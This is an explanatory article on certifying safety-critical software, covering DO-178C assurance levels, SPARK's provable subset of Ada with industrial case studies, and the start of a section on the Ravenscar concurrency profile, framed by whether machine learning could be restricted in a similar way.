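# SPARK, the Ravenscar profile and whether a restricted subset of machine learning could be certified

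## Certification and language subsets

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada. Its designers left out features that prevent mathematical proof, so that a tool can show, before a program runs, that it contains none of the run-time errors that the language defines, such as overflow, division by zero or an out-of-range array index. The Ravenscar profile is a subset of Ada's features for running several tasks concurrently, and it lets engineers check in advance that every task will meet its deadline. Both serve industries in which software needs certification, an authority's formal finding, based on evidence, that a system meets the safety rules for its intended use. Whether machine learning could be restricted to similar effect is disputed.

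### Evidence graded by consequence

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes all certification as the scrutiny of an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims about its safety. Some of the evidence concerns the product, such as test results or proofs, and some concerns the process, such as the developers' qualifications or the coding rules they followed. Civil aviation is a good example because its rules require more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

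An applicant first works out how each function of an aircraft could fail and how serious each failure would be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sorts these failures into five classes and gives a tolerable frequency for all but the mildest. The worst failure that a piece of software could lead to then determines its assurance level, a grade of rigour.

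| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too burdened to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
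| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The numbers are aids to judgement, and meeting them is not enough. Certification also generally requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Rushby reconstructs the strictest figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or roughly 10⁷ hours in total. The reconstruction assumes that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. If none of those hundred failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

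Nobody can measure such a rate by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA regards exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems as impossible or impractical, and it accepts "development assurance" instead, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. More of this work is required where a failure would be worse. Rushby points out that the tolerable rates are probabilities, while the extra work required for more serious failures all concerns correctness, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure.

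### Requirements, traces and tests

For software, the usual guide to that work is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011 to replace DO-178B of 1992. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable means of showing compliance, though not the only one. An applicant who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. In a June 2026 status list, the FAA (2026) included a supplement to DO-178C, still in preparation, on off-the-shelf and open-source software.

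Developers start from the requirements that the aircraft's designers have allocated to software. They refine these into high-level requirements, which specify what the software must do, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then into source code, which a compiler turns into executable code. Traceability is the record that links each item to the one it came from. If a high-level requirement calls for a warning when cabin altitude passes 10,000 feet, a reviewer should be able to trace it to a comparison in the code and to the tests that exercise that comparison. The reviewer should also be able to trace any line of code back to the requirement that explains why it exists. These checks reveal requirements that have not been fully implemented, as well as code that is suspect because no requirement explains its purpose.

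Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code, and include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. Then they measure how much of the code those tests exercised. How far all this goes depends on the level. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C one level at a time:

- At Level D, developers show, roughly, that the high-level requirements properly refine the system's requirements and that the executable code meets them.
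- Level C brings in low-level requirements, and the tests must reach every statement in the code.
- Level B requires tests that take every decision both ways. People independent of the developers must do more of the checking.
- Level A widens that independence again and adds a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage. Tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a branch that depends on "A and B", three tests will do: both true, only A false, only B false.

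Level E has no objectives. By Rushby's count, DO-178B had 28 objectives at Level D, 57 at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A, so the largest increase was from D to C.

The Level A coverage measure has two benefits besides making testing thorough. First, developers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so, as Rushby observes, they can pass only if their requirements branch in about as much detail as the code does. Second, the measure exposes code that no requirement can reach. Any substitute for this kind of testing also has to provide these two benefits.

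The evidence that the whole scheme works is mostly historical. Holloway and Graydon looked for stated reasons why meeting a given set of objectives should be sufficient, and in most places found none. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error, but he gave part of the credit to the industry's safety culture and slow pace of change. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The code implemented its requirements, but these were wrong. DO-178C offers little protection against such errors because, as Holloway and Graydon stress, it relies on a separate process to get the system's requirements right.

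### Proof in place of some tests

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that verification under these rules can cost projects up to seven times as much as other development work. One response is DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that lets applicants use formal methods, which combine mathematically defined models of software with analyses that cover every possible execution. Under DO-333, a proof can replace some tests.

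Airbus had already been doing this by special agreement with the authorities. In what it calls unit proof, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract, with a precondition that must hold when a piece of code starts and a postcondition that must hold when it finishes. An engineer then writes the code in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the contract for all inputs that satisfy the precondition. Unit proof replaced some of the unit testing for critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall, largely because it made maintenance easier.

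Structural coverage doesn't apply to a proof, because a proof doesn't run any code. DO-333 therefore replaces it with four checks. Engineers must justify every assumption behind the proofs, show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, show that each output depends only on the inputs it should, and review the code for parts that don't implement any requirement. They must also show that what they proved about the source code remains true after compilation. Airbus still used tests to check the integration of software with hardware.

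None of this removes the weakness that the 737 MAX exposed. A proof shows that a program meets a written requirement in every case its assumptions allow, such as an assumption about the range of values a sensor can return. Formal methods cannot, in general, find a requirement that nobody thought of.

### Why full languages resist analysis

A proof tool analyzes a model of the program text. The analysis is sound if it never reports that a property is true when it can be false, which requires the model to capture everything the program might do. Full programming languages contain features that make such a model very hard to build.

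Undefined behaviour is one reason to restrict a language, because source code that triggers it doesn't determine what the machine will do. The C standard leaves the result of signed integer overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that overflow never happens. If a programmer guards against overflow by testing whether `x + 1 < x`, the compiler may delete the test.

Aliasing, where two names refer to the same memory location, makes a procedure hard to analyze on its own. Suppose a procedure sets X to 1 and then sets Y to 2. X ends up as 1 if the two are separate variables, but as 2 if the caller passed the same variable by reference for both. A tool therefore has to account for every call to determine the final value of X.

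Another problem is unbounded memory use. A routine that calls itself once for each level of nesting in its input uses more memory with every call. An aircraft's computer has a fixed amount of memory, and unless something limits the nesting, an engineer cannot calculate how much the routine will need.

Safety-critical developers have mostly dealt with such problems by forbidding the features that cause them, though better tools also help. ISO/IEC's *Guide for the use of the Ada programming language* (2000), a technical report on high-integrity systems, starts from the observation that no mainstream high-level language guarantees that all its programs are predictable and analysable. Developers therefore have to control which parts of any language they use. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general international standard for functional safety, highly recommends using a language subset at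 the upper two of its four integrity levels. MISRA C, which began in the British motor industry, defines a subset of C through rules that restrict or ban hazardous constructs, including dynamic memory allocation.

Which features a language subset should forbid depends on what developers want to prove about their programs. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for the use of the Ada Programming Language* (1998), a working draft, states that developers must choose their analysis methods before they define the subset. It therefore rates Ada's features against groups of techniques, such as flow analysis, timing analysis and the analysis of memory use. A loop with no fixed upper limit, for example, makes it difficult to bound a program's worst-case execution time but does not hinder tracing which variables the program reads and writes. The draft also warns against forbidding too much, because programmers who lack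 the expressive power they need will build complicated workarounds that cause errors of their own.

### What there is to restrict in machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds further numbers, and applies a simple non-linear step to the results. In one common design, a layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the added numbers. Training sets the weights and the added numbers. An algorithm repeatedly runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts these numbers slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs. A learned function is a mapping from inputs to outputs that is produced by training rather than written by a person.

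The chain of evidence that DO-178C requires is hard to establish for a neural network. An engineer can trace a comparison in conventional code to the requirement for a cabin-pressure warning, but ordinarily can't trace one of a network's millions of weights to a specific requirement. Structural coverage doesn't help much either, because the same few lines of multiplication and addition run for every input, whether the answer is good or bad.

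"Restricting machine learning" can mean restricting the model, the inference code, or the way people train and use the model. Restrictions on the model limit which kinds of layer it may contain, how large it may be, and what file format describes it. The inference code is the software that evaluates the model. People write it in ordinary programming languages, so the usual subsets of those languages apply to it. Restrictions on training and use cover the data people collect, whether the weights may change after release, the conditions in which the system may operate, and whether a simpler component can override its output. Success with one of the three doesn't carry over to the others. Correct inference code will still compute a bad model's wrong answers, and badly written code can overrun an array however carefully people chose the training data.

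Could some set of restrictions on any of these let an authority certify a machine-learning system on evidence as good as it demands of other software, and if so, up to which assurance level? Some engineers would restrict the model format and the deployed code. Others would restrict the model itself enough for tools to prove how it behaves. Others would leave the model unrestricted and certify a monitor around it, and still others would control how the model is trained and used, and rely on process and tests. Much of their disagreement is about whether a learned function has a specification that anyone could prove it against, and whether proof is practical for models large enough to be useful.

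## SPARK: a subset of Ada that can be proved free of run-time errors

Engineers have used SPARK on industrial projects since the early 1990s, so there is a long record of the benefits and drawbacks of its restrictions.

### Origins and aims

In the mid-1980s a team at the University of Southampton, which included Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings, had modest success in verifying programs written in a subset of Pascal. The team then set out to design a verification system that people could use to develop safety-critical software. This looked unrealistic at the time. Most systems programmers worked in C, whose heavy use of pointers seemed to put it out of reach of verification tools. Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, list the team's six goals:

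- Soundness: the results should hold for every compiler and every target machine.
- Sufficient completeness: the tools should raise few false alarms, even about non-trivial properties.
- Formality: it should be possible to give the language an unambiguous mathematical definition.
- Scalability: the analysis of an industrial program should take a reasonable time.
- Modularity: developers should be able to verify parts of a program before the rest exists.
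- Expressiveness: the language should be rich enough for real embedded systems, and its specifications should cover more than a list of common errors.

These goals conflict. For instance, a tool that never misses an error will raise some false alarms, and developers soon lose patience with them. In a 2016 lecture, *Industrial Applications of Static Verification*, Chapman joked that a tool for a full language such as C or Ada can meet any three and a half of five similar goals. SPARK's designers refused to compromise on soundness and gave up language features instead.

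SPARK's designers started from Ada because it already had much of what they needed. An Ada module has a specification that other modules can see and a body that contains the code, so the specification is a natural place to attach a contract. Ada programmers also routinely declare numeric types that fit the problem, such as a speed between 0 and 400, and these ranges give a proof tool facts that someone would otherwise have to write as annotations. Ada can also pass whole arrays and records to a procedure without explicit pointers.

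### What the designers left out

*The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999) lists the Ada features that SPARK lacked in the 1990s, including side effects in functions, aliasing, pointers, recursion, exceptions, generics, gotos and concurrent tasks. Most of these omissions simplified a particular step of the analysis.

A function has a side effect if it changes something as well as returning a result. Suppose F adds one to a global variable and G returns its value. The value of F + G then depends on which function runs first, and Ada leaves that choice to the compiler. Without side effects the order makes no difference, so one proof is valid for every compiler. The tool can also treat each function as a mathematical function and use calls to it directly in logical formulas.

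Under the ban on aliasing, an assignment to one variable can't change another, so the tool updates only one value in its formulas. The ban is easy to enforce in a language without pointers. At each call, the tool compares the names of the variables passed as parameters with each other and with those of the global variables the called code uses.

Pointers are the main source of aliasing. Chapman explained in his lecture that without pointers, the tool no longer needed a model of memory and addresses, and that the logic Tony Hoare published in 1969 for reasoning about programs was enough. Programmers could still build linked structures by storing elements in an array and using array indexes as links.

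Recursion makes it hard to bound memory use. Because early SPARK had neither recursion nor pointers, King and colleagues could use a simple analysis of the compiled code to calculate the most stack memory their program would ever need.

When an operation fails, an exception transfers control to a handler, possibly several calls away. With handlers, almost any arithmetic operation could cause such a jump, and the tool would have to follow every one. Without them, control could move only along paths visible in the text. SPARK programs also had no way to recover from an exception, so developers had to show that none could occur. *Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider* (2017) calls this the main verification task.

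Generic code is a template that programmers fill in with particular types or procedures. AdaCore's *Language Restrictions*, part of the user's guide for the 2025 release, explains that verifying a template for all possible uses would require lengthy contracts on its parameters. The tool from AdaCore, which sells Ada compilers and develops SPARK with the engineering firm Capgemini, now analyzes each filled-in copy separately. The guide also gives practical reasons for two bans that remain. A backward goto can create a loop that the tool doesn't recognize, and loops need special treatment in a proof. Ada's "controlled types" make the compiler insert calls that don't appear in the source code, so the tool couldn't point to a line if a proof about one of those calls failed.

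### From program text to proof

The current tool, GNATprove, first checks that code stays within the subset. It then performs flow analysis, which traces the variables each path through the code reads and writes, without considering their values. This finds any variable the program might read before giving it a value. Flow analysis has to come before proof because the proofs assume that every variable a program reads holds valid data.

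GNATprove next translates the program into the language of a verification platform called Why3, which generates verification conditions. These are logical formulas, and if all of them are true, the properties they represent hold on every run. AdaCore's *Basic Examples* includes a procedure much like this one:

```ada
procedure Increment (X : in out Integer) with
  Pre  => X < Integer'Last,
  Post => X = X'Old + 1
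is
begin
  X := X + 1;
end Increment;
```

`Integer'Last` is the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, and `X'Old` is the value of X when the procedure starts. The addition could overflow, so Why3 generates the condition that if X < 2,147,483,647, then X + 1 ≤ 2,147,483,647. For the postcondition, it works backwards through the code, replacing the final value of X with the expression assigned to it. This leaves X'Old + 1 = X'Old + 1 to prove. Developers can also execute contracts during testing, so there is a further condition that the postcondition itself must not overflow.

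GNATprove then tries to prove these conditions automatically, mainly with the SMT solvers Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3. A solver proves a condition by showing that no values of the variables could make it false. If the attempt fails, GNATprove can often display values for which the program would go wrong. A solver may also run out of time before determining whether the condition holds. Solvers differ in their strengths, so GNATprove can give each condition to several and accept a proof from any one.

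GNATprove checks one subprogram (a procedure or function) at a time. When one subprogram calls another, GNATprove proves that the precondition holds at the call and then assumes the postcondition, usually without looking at the called subprogram's code. AdaCore gives the example of a version of Increment that has a precondition but no postcondition. A caller sets X to 0 and increments it twice. GNATprove proves that the first call is safe but not the second, because nothing in the contract limits the value of X after the first call, even though that value is 1. Adding the postcondition allows GNATprove to prove the second call safe. Checking subprograms separately requires developers to write more contracts, but it also splits the analysis of a large program into many small tasks that a computer with many processors can handle in parallel.

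Loops need a similar kind of help. This one sets part of an array to zero:

```ada
for J in From .. To loop
  T (J) := 0;
  pragma Loop_Invariant
    (for all K in From .. J => T (K) = 0);
end loop;
```

The loop invariant is a statement that must be true every time execution reaches it. GNATprove proves it by induction, showing that it holds on the first pass and that if it holds on one pass, it also holds on the next. When the loop ends, J has reached `To`, so the whole range is zero. A complete proof may also need the fact that the loop left the rest of the array unchanged. GNATprove can work that out here. In harder cases the developer has to write it into the invariant, which Chapman and colleagues report people often forget to do.

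### A specification that comes with the language

The following function calculates the average of two non-negative integers:

```ada
function Average (A, B : Natural) return Natural is
  ((A + B) / 2);
```

`Natural` is Ada's type for whole numbers from 0 up to, in this case, 2,147,483,647. The average of two such numbers always fits within the type, but their sum may not. GNATprove reports that the addition might overflow and gives a counterexample, such as A = 2,147,483,647 and B = 1. Suppose that the numbers are in fact sensor readings that never exceed 1,000. The developer can declare this in the type:

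```ada
subtype Reading is Integer range 0 .. 1000;

function Average (A, B : Reading) return Reading is
  ((A + B) / 2);
```

The sum is now at most 2,000. GNATprove needs no contract or other annotation to prove that the sum cannot overflow and that the result is between 0 and 1,000. Callers must now pass numbers within range, and GNATprove checks that they do.

Nobody had to specify what Average is for, because the Ada standard defines what counts as an error in operations such as arithmetic, array indexing and division. The standard requires a run-time check wherever such an error could occur. According to AdaCore's *Introduction* to the SPARK reference manual, SPARK requires proof that each check will pass, even if the developer has told the compiler to leave the check out of the finished program. This specification is part of the language, so it is the same for a flight computer as for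 a payroll system. It can also be used for the inference code that evaluates a neural network, but no language standard defines what counts as an error in a learned function.

Developers usually have to write some contracts and loop invariants to complete these proofs. They need far fewer than they would to prove what a program does, and the tool also checks them. According to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, part of the current user's guide, the provers typically prove 95% to 98% of run-time checks automatically. Developers can then switch off the checks, which usually add about 10% to the finished program's running time.

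A program proved free of run-time errors can still return the wrong result. Someone could avoid the overflow in the original Average by writing A + (B − A) / 2. This can't overflow for non-negative integers, but Ada rounds the division towards zero, so for A = 3 and B = 2 the new version returns 3 where the old one returned 2. Neither answer is a run-time error, and GNATprove would report a problem only if a contract specified how to round. In a plainer example from AdaCore, a procedure meant to swap X and Y sets X to Y and then Y to X, which leaves both with the old value of Y. Without a contract, GNATprove only warns that the program never uses the initial value of X. With a postcondition that describes a swap, the proof fails and GNATprove produces a counterexample.

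### Five levels of use

Developers have never had to prove everything. When the Eurofighter Typhoon programme chose SPARK for its most critical systems in the early 1990s, provers and computers were weak, so the programme began with only the language subset and flow analysis. AdaCore and the French electronics company Thales later divided the possible uses of SPARK into five levels. These grade what developers prove, unlike aviation's Levels A to E, which grade how bad a failure would be.

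| SPARK level | What the analysis establishes | Where AdaCore recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the subset | As a step towards the other levels |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised variables and no harmful aliasing | As much of the code as possible |
| Silver | No run-time errors | Critical software, by default |
| Gold | Chosen key properties hold | Code with specific safety or security properties |
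| Platinum | The code meets a complete functional specification | Small parts with the highest integrity needs |

Silver and Gold require the same analysis but differ in what developers have put in the contracts. A Gold property might be that a lift never moves while its doors are open. Tests can't cover every state in which the lift might move with its doors open, but the property is short and may be easy to prove.

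*Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross, Foliard and colleagues, 2019) describes how Altran UK, the engineering company that had inherited SPARK from its original developers, chose among these levels according to how serious a failure would be. Silver was the default in every case, though its engineers sometimes settled for Bronze for the least critical software. For software comparable to aviation's Levels A and B, they might go on to Gold or Platinum, depending on whether they had other ways to verify what the software did. They rarely considered Platinum for anything less critical.

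### Proof compared with testing on SHOLIS

The most detailed evidence comes from SHOLIS, a system that warns the crew of a naval ship when conditions are outside the limits for helicopter operations. The British firm Praxis wrote it in the 1990s under a Ministry of Defence standard that required formal methods. The software had about 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements, and 74,000 lines of SPARK annotations.

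King and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, report that before writing code, engineers specified the system in Z, a mathematical notation, and wrote about 150 proofs that the specification was consistent and had the required safety properties. The engineers later used the SPARK tools to generate about 9,000 verification conditions from the code, 5,900 for run-time errors and 3,100 for functional and safety properties. The tools of the time proved 6,800 automatically, and engineers dealt with almost all of the others in an interactive proof tool.

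The team also recorded how many faults it found in each phase of the project and how much effort each phase took. The last column of the table below is each phase's share of the faults divided by its share of the effort.

| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Z specification | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Proof of the code | 5.5 | 4 | 1.4 |
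| Integration test | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Unit test | 16 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Proof of the specification was by far the most efficient way to find faults, though it had the advantage of coming first. Proof of the code was about twice as efficient as unit testing, even though it came after much of the unit testing, when fewer faults were left.

However, the comparison counts all faults equally. King and colleagues had not yet analyzed how serious the faults were, and their impressions are less favourable to code proof than the counts. Most of the faults that proof found were run-time errors that could occur only in unlikely circumstances, while unit and integration testing found several that could have appeared in normal use. Two of these were in small but critical calculations where the SPARK tools couldn't reason precisely about rounding. Code proof also found one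 significant fault that testing had missed, a path through the program that broke a safety-related condition. Once the developer understood it, they could put the real system into an invalid state with a few button presses.

The project also showed that a proof about source code can depend on the compiler. The team found a bug in the compiler's optimiser and had to turn the optimiser off. The compiler also once allocated memory dynamically for a large temporary variable, as the Ada standard permits, although the team had planned for a fixed amount of memory. GNATprove can have bugs too. AdaCore's *SPARK Architecture, Quality Assurance and Maturity* describes a list, published for each release, that marks any known bug that could hide a real problem in a program.

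Better provers and faster computers have since reduced both the time proof takes and the number of conditions left unproved. In a mailing list post, Grazebrook (2016, *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*) quotes a later experiment in which a four-core computer from about 2013 reran the whole SHOLIS proof in 11 minutes and left 440 conditions unproved. The original run had taken weeks and left 2,200.

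### Results from later projects

Flow analysis alone can be valuable. Lockheed wrote about 80% of the core software for the mission computer of its C-130J transport aircraft in SPARK and did no proofs before testing. It reported saving 80% of its expected budget for modified condition/decision coverage, the test measure required at Level A (Chapman, 2000, *Industrial Experience with SPARK*). The code reportedly reached this testing with less than a tenth of the usual density of faults. Chapman, who worked for the company that made the SPARK tools, partly credits Lockheed's mature processes and formal requirements. He also recalls engineers spending about 30 person-days on a test rig without finding a data-flow error that the SPARK tool then exposed in about an hour.

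The US National Security Agency used Tokeneer, a biometric system for controlling access to a secure room, to test whether formal methods were practical. Praxis wrote about 10,000 lines of SPARK for it. The agency found no bugs before it published the whole project in 2008, and by 2016, according to Chapman's lecture, outsiders had found only four or five. Thomas (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, writes that the agency had never seen higher productivity on a software project, but adds that the team was exceptional. Tokeneer was a small program written by an exceptional team, so it shows little about what an average team would achieve.

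iFACTS is a better test of scale. British air traffic controllers have used it since late 2011 to predict the paths of aircraft and detect conflicts between them. Bishop (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5*, quotes Chapman's figures for one version in operation. It had about 250,000 lines of SPARK, which produced 152,927 verification conditions, and the tools proved 98.76% of these with no help. Proving everything from scratch took about three hours on a server that cost around £2,000. After a small change it took about 15 minutes, because the tools reused earlier results, so developers repeated the proof before they committed any change. The 2024 article by Chapman and colleagues gives lower figures, more than 200,000 lines and over 120,000 conditions, perhaps for a different version.

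Bishop, who knew from experience how slow it is to review such results by hand, asked how long the remaining conditions had taken. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, replied that 1,701 of them had needed extra rules, which engineers wrote and checked once and the prover could then reuse. People had reviewed the last 200 and marked them as acceptable. Nobody had recorded the time, because developers did this as part of their normal work, so the effort behind the most impressive SPARK result is partly unknown. All these conditions concern run-time errors, so proving them shows that iFACTS won't crash on an overflow or a bad array index, not that its predictions are right.

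Most of these figures come from people who built or sold SPARK, so the trials that Thales ran in 2016 and 2017 are a useful complement, even though AdaCore supported them and co-wrote the report. The engineers knew Ada but not formal methods. Results varied widely:

- One team tried to move about 300,000 lines of mature Ada into the subset. It had allowed five person-days and didn't finish in that time because there was so much code. Pointers were the most prominent feature that it had to replace.
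- Another worked on software that Thales had used for about 15 years to generate code for reading and writing data. Proving one property about buffer overflow took two person-days, and it revealed a dormant weakness that the regular tests had missed.
- A third chose 7,000 lines of a control system that defined its permitted changes of state. It took less than a person-day to prove that there were no run-time errors and less than another to write the contracts. The safety properties then went through automatically with little difficulty.
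- An experienced Ada programmer spent less than an hour setting up tests for a numerical procedure of under ten lines. Writing useful contracts for the same procedure took about ten times as long.

The numerical procedure was supposed to increase a time value, and its first postcondition stated that the new time would be greater than the old one. That is false for large floating-point numbers, because a small enough increment is lost in rounding. The team weakened the condition to "greater than or equal to" and still couldn't prove it. Thales decided not to attempt Gold-level proofs of numerical computations in the near future. Automatic provers still have difficulty with long floating-point calculations and with multiplication and division in general, as AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* confirms, and neural networks consist mostly of such arithmetic.

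The best-known commercial user is the chip company NVIDIA, which began using SPARK for selected firmware in 2019. Chapman and colleagues report that NVIDIA later trained more staff and extended its use of SPARK to code that checks the integrity of firmware images, device drivers for cars and parts of an operating system. This is evidence that a large company found SPARK worth expanding, but their account gives no figures for faults or costs that would show how much NVIDIA gained.

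### The price of full functional proof

At Platinum level, developers have to specify every output of every subprogram, and the provers often can't prove unaided that the code meets its specification. Developers help them by writing ghost code, which exists only for specification and proof. The tool ensures that ghost code can't affect the real program, and the compiler leaves it out of the finished product. Ghost code might record the value a variable had at the start of a procedure, or set out the steps of a proof that the provers can't find.

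A proof can need a lot of ghost code. Chapman and colleagues report that proving a sorting algorithm took about as much ghost code as ordinary code. For a library of red-black trees, a data structure that keeps items in order, the contracts were twice as long as the code and the ghost code was five times as long. A library for arithmetic on very large integers also needed five times as much ghost code as code, even though its contracts were only about a tenth as long as the code.

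When a proof needs this much guidance, often only one of the provers can complete a given step, and a small change to the program or to GNATprove may cause that prover to fail. Someone then has to repair the proof, even if the program is still correct. AdaCore describes Platinum as rare and usually confined to small parts of an application.

### How the subset grew

As provers and analysis methods improved, the designers brought back many of the features they had removed. Versions before 2014 were very strict. GCC's *SPARK_05*, which documents a compiler option for checking code against the 2005 version, lists bans on user-defined operators, default values for parameters and every kind of goto. The 2012 revision of Ada added contracts to the main language, and the SPARK team redesigned the subset and rebuilt its tools around them. This version, SPARK 2014, restored generics and arrays sized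 at run time.

Pointers took longer to add to SPARK. Jaloyan's *Safe Pointers in SPARK 2014* (2017) called their absence the language's main limitation, because it could force programmers into complex workarounds. According to *Recursive Data Structures in SPARK* (2020), adding pointers had seemed impossible without also allowing aliasing, until the Rust language popularised a solution based on ownership.

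Under this approach, only one pointer at a time has permission to change a given piece of memory. If a program copies pointer X to pointer Y, ownership passes to Y, and GNATprove rejects any later attempt to read or change that memory through X. X can also lend ownership to Y temporarily, so a program can use Y to step through a list and X regains the whole list at the end. GNATprove can then treat a pointer as an ordinary value that may be empty, so the verification conditions look much like those for a program without pointers. This narrower restriction, which SPARK has supported since 2019, still prevents harmful aliasing. It allows lists and trees, but not structures in which two pointers lead to the same element, such as doubly linked lists.

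| Ada feature | SPARK in the 1990s | SPARK in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers | No | Yes, under ownership rules |
| Side effects in functions | No | Only in specially marked functions, which programmers can call only on the right-hand side of an assignment |
| Recursion | No | Yes, with an optional measure that must shrink at each call, to prove that the recursion ends |
| Exceptions | No | Yes, with contracts for the cases in which a procedure may raise one |
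| Generics | No | Yes, with a separate analysis of each filled-in copy |
| Concurrent tasks | No | Yes, within the Ravenscar profile or its extension, Jorvik |
| Goto | No | Forwards only |
| Harmful aliasing | No | No |

SPARK's growth removed one advantage of the original subset, which let engineers calculate in advance how much memory a program would need. Programs can now use recursion and allocate memory as they run, and SPARK's guarantee against run-time errors doesn't cover running out of memory. Projects that need that assurance have to get it by other means.

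### Why adoption stayed narrow

Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that, after more than three decades, people still see program verification as a niche activity for the most critical projects. They believe that wider use depends mostly on education. The need for training was also a major theme in *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, which covered 31 people at nine US aerospace companies and agencies. The survey selected people for their interest in formal methods or experience with them, so it may understate the resistance elsewhere. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), based on interviews with 30 practitioners, also found that the work demands a high level of expertise. Its interviewees mentioned other obstacles, such as the effort of maintaining proofs, awkward tools and too little control over automatic provers. *The Prover Is the Judge*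 (2026) describes AI coding agents that write SPARK code and repair it until GNATprove accepts it. Such agents may reduce the need for human expertise.

Existing code is another obstacle, as Thales found with its 300,000 lines. SPARK works best when developers adopt it before designing a program, but most organisations already have large amounts of software in other languages. Projects can mix SPARK with ordinary Ada or C, but the proofs then depend on assumptions about the unproved parts, which someone has to test or review.

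Chapman's 2000 paper describes a control system project that applied SPARK too late. The system was at the highest safety level, and the team had chosen SPARK because of its regulators' requirements. The team decided to write and test the software first and convert it to SPARK afterwards. Design and coding went quickly, but the team's design tool had generated code that kept all the program's data in global variables, which is poor practice in SPARK, and some of the code broke the rules of the subset. Developers had to make late changes that they thought distorted their design. Progress slowed, the finished system didn't meet its requirements, and when Chapman wrote, the team was reconsidering what to build.

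## The Ravenscar profile: concurrency restricted so that deadlines can be checked

In the 1990s, SPARK and other Ada subsets for critical software banned concurrent tasks. Yet control software usually does several jobs at once, each at its own rate. A flight computer might read a sensor every 10 milliseconds, adjust a control surface every 20 and refresh a display every 50. A correct output that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. The Ravenscar profile brought tasks back in a form simple enough for engineers to calculate the longest time each could take to respond.

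### Scheduling by hand

The older practice was the cyclic executive, a control program that repeatedly calls a fixed sequence of procedures. *The Cyclic Executive Model and Ada* (Baker and Shaw, 1988) describes how engineers divide time into frames, usually of equal length, with a hardware timer marking the start of each. No frame can be longer than the shortest period of any job. If a job doesn't fit into the time available in a frame, the engineers have to split its code into pieces.

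The example has four jobs. A takes 1 unit of time and B takes 3, and both must run every 10 units. C takes 2 and D takes 8, and both must run every 20. A and B together use 4 units of every 10-unit frame, which leaves 6 units. D needs 8, so the programmer splits it into pieces of 2 and 6 units.

| Frame | Jobs, in order | Time used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | A, B, C, first piece of D | 8 of 10 |
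| 10 to 20 | A, B, second piece of D | 10 of 10 |

The schedule then repeats. Anyone who trusts the execution times can see from the table that every job meets its deadline. Jobs never interrupt each other, so they can share data safely.

Changing one task can force changes to others. Suppose a new version of A takes 2 units. The second frame now needs 11 units and overruns. To fix the schedule, a programmer has to move one unit of work from the second piece of D to the first, although nothing about D has changed and its code may have no convenient place for the new cut. Hood, in *Ada and Cyclic Runtime Scheduling*, concludes that such systems end up with code organized by running time rather than function, and that they need constant and expensive maintenance. Irregular events are also hard to schedule. The usual solution is to check for them at fixed times and reserve enough time for the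 worst case, even if it almost never happens.

Ada had offered an alternative since 1983. A programmer could write each job as a separate task, and the run-time system (library code that the compiler adds to a program) would share the processor among the tasks. *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile in high integrity systems* (Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega, 2017) explains that the early high-integrity subsets excluded tasks as non-deterministic and inefficient. The order in which tasks ran depended on events and on the run-time system, and nobody could put a reliable limit on how long one task might wait for another. Baker and Shaw expected that developers who had to choose between Ada and deterministic scheduling might reject Ada.

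Two developments changed this. Scheduling theorists worked out how to check deadlines even when tasks interrupt each other, provided the tasks interact only in limited ways. The 1995 revision of Ada then added features that matched the theory.

### From a Yorkshire hotel to an ISO specification

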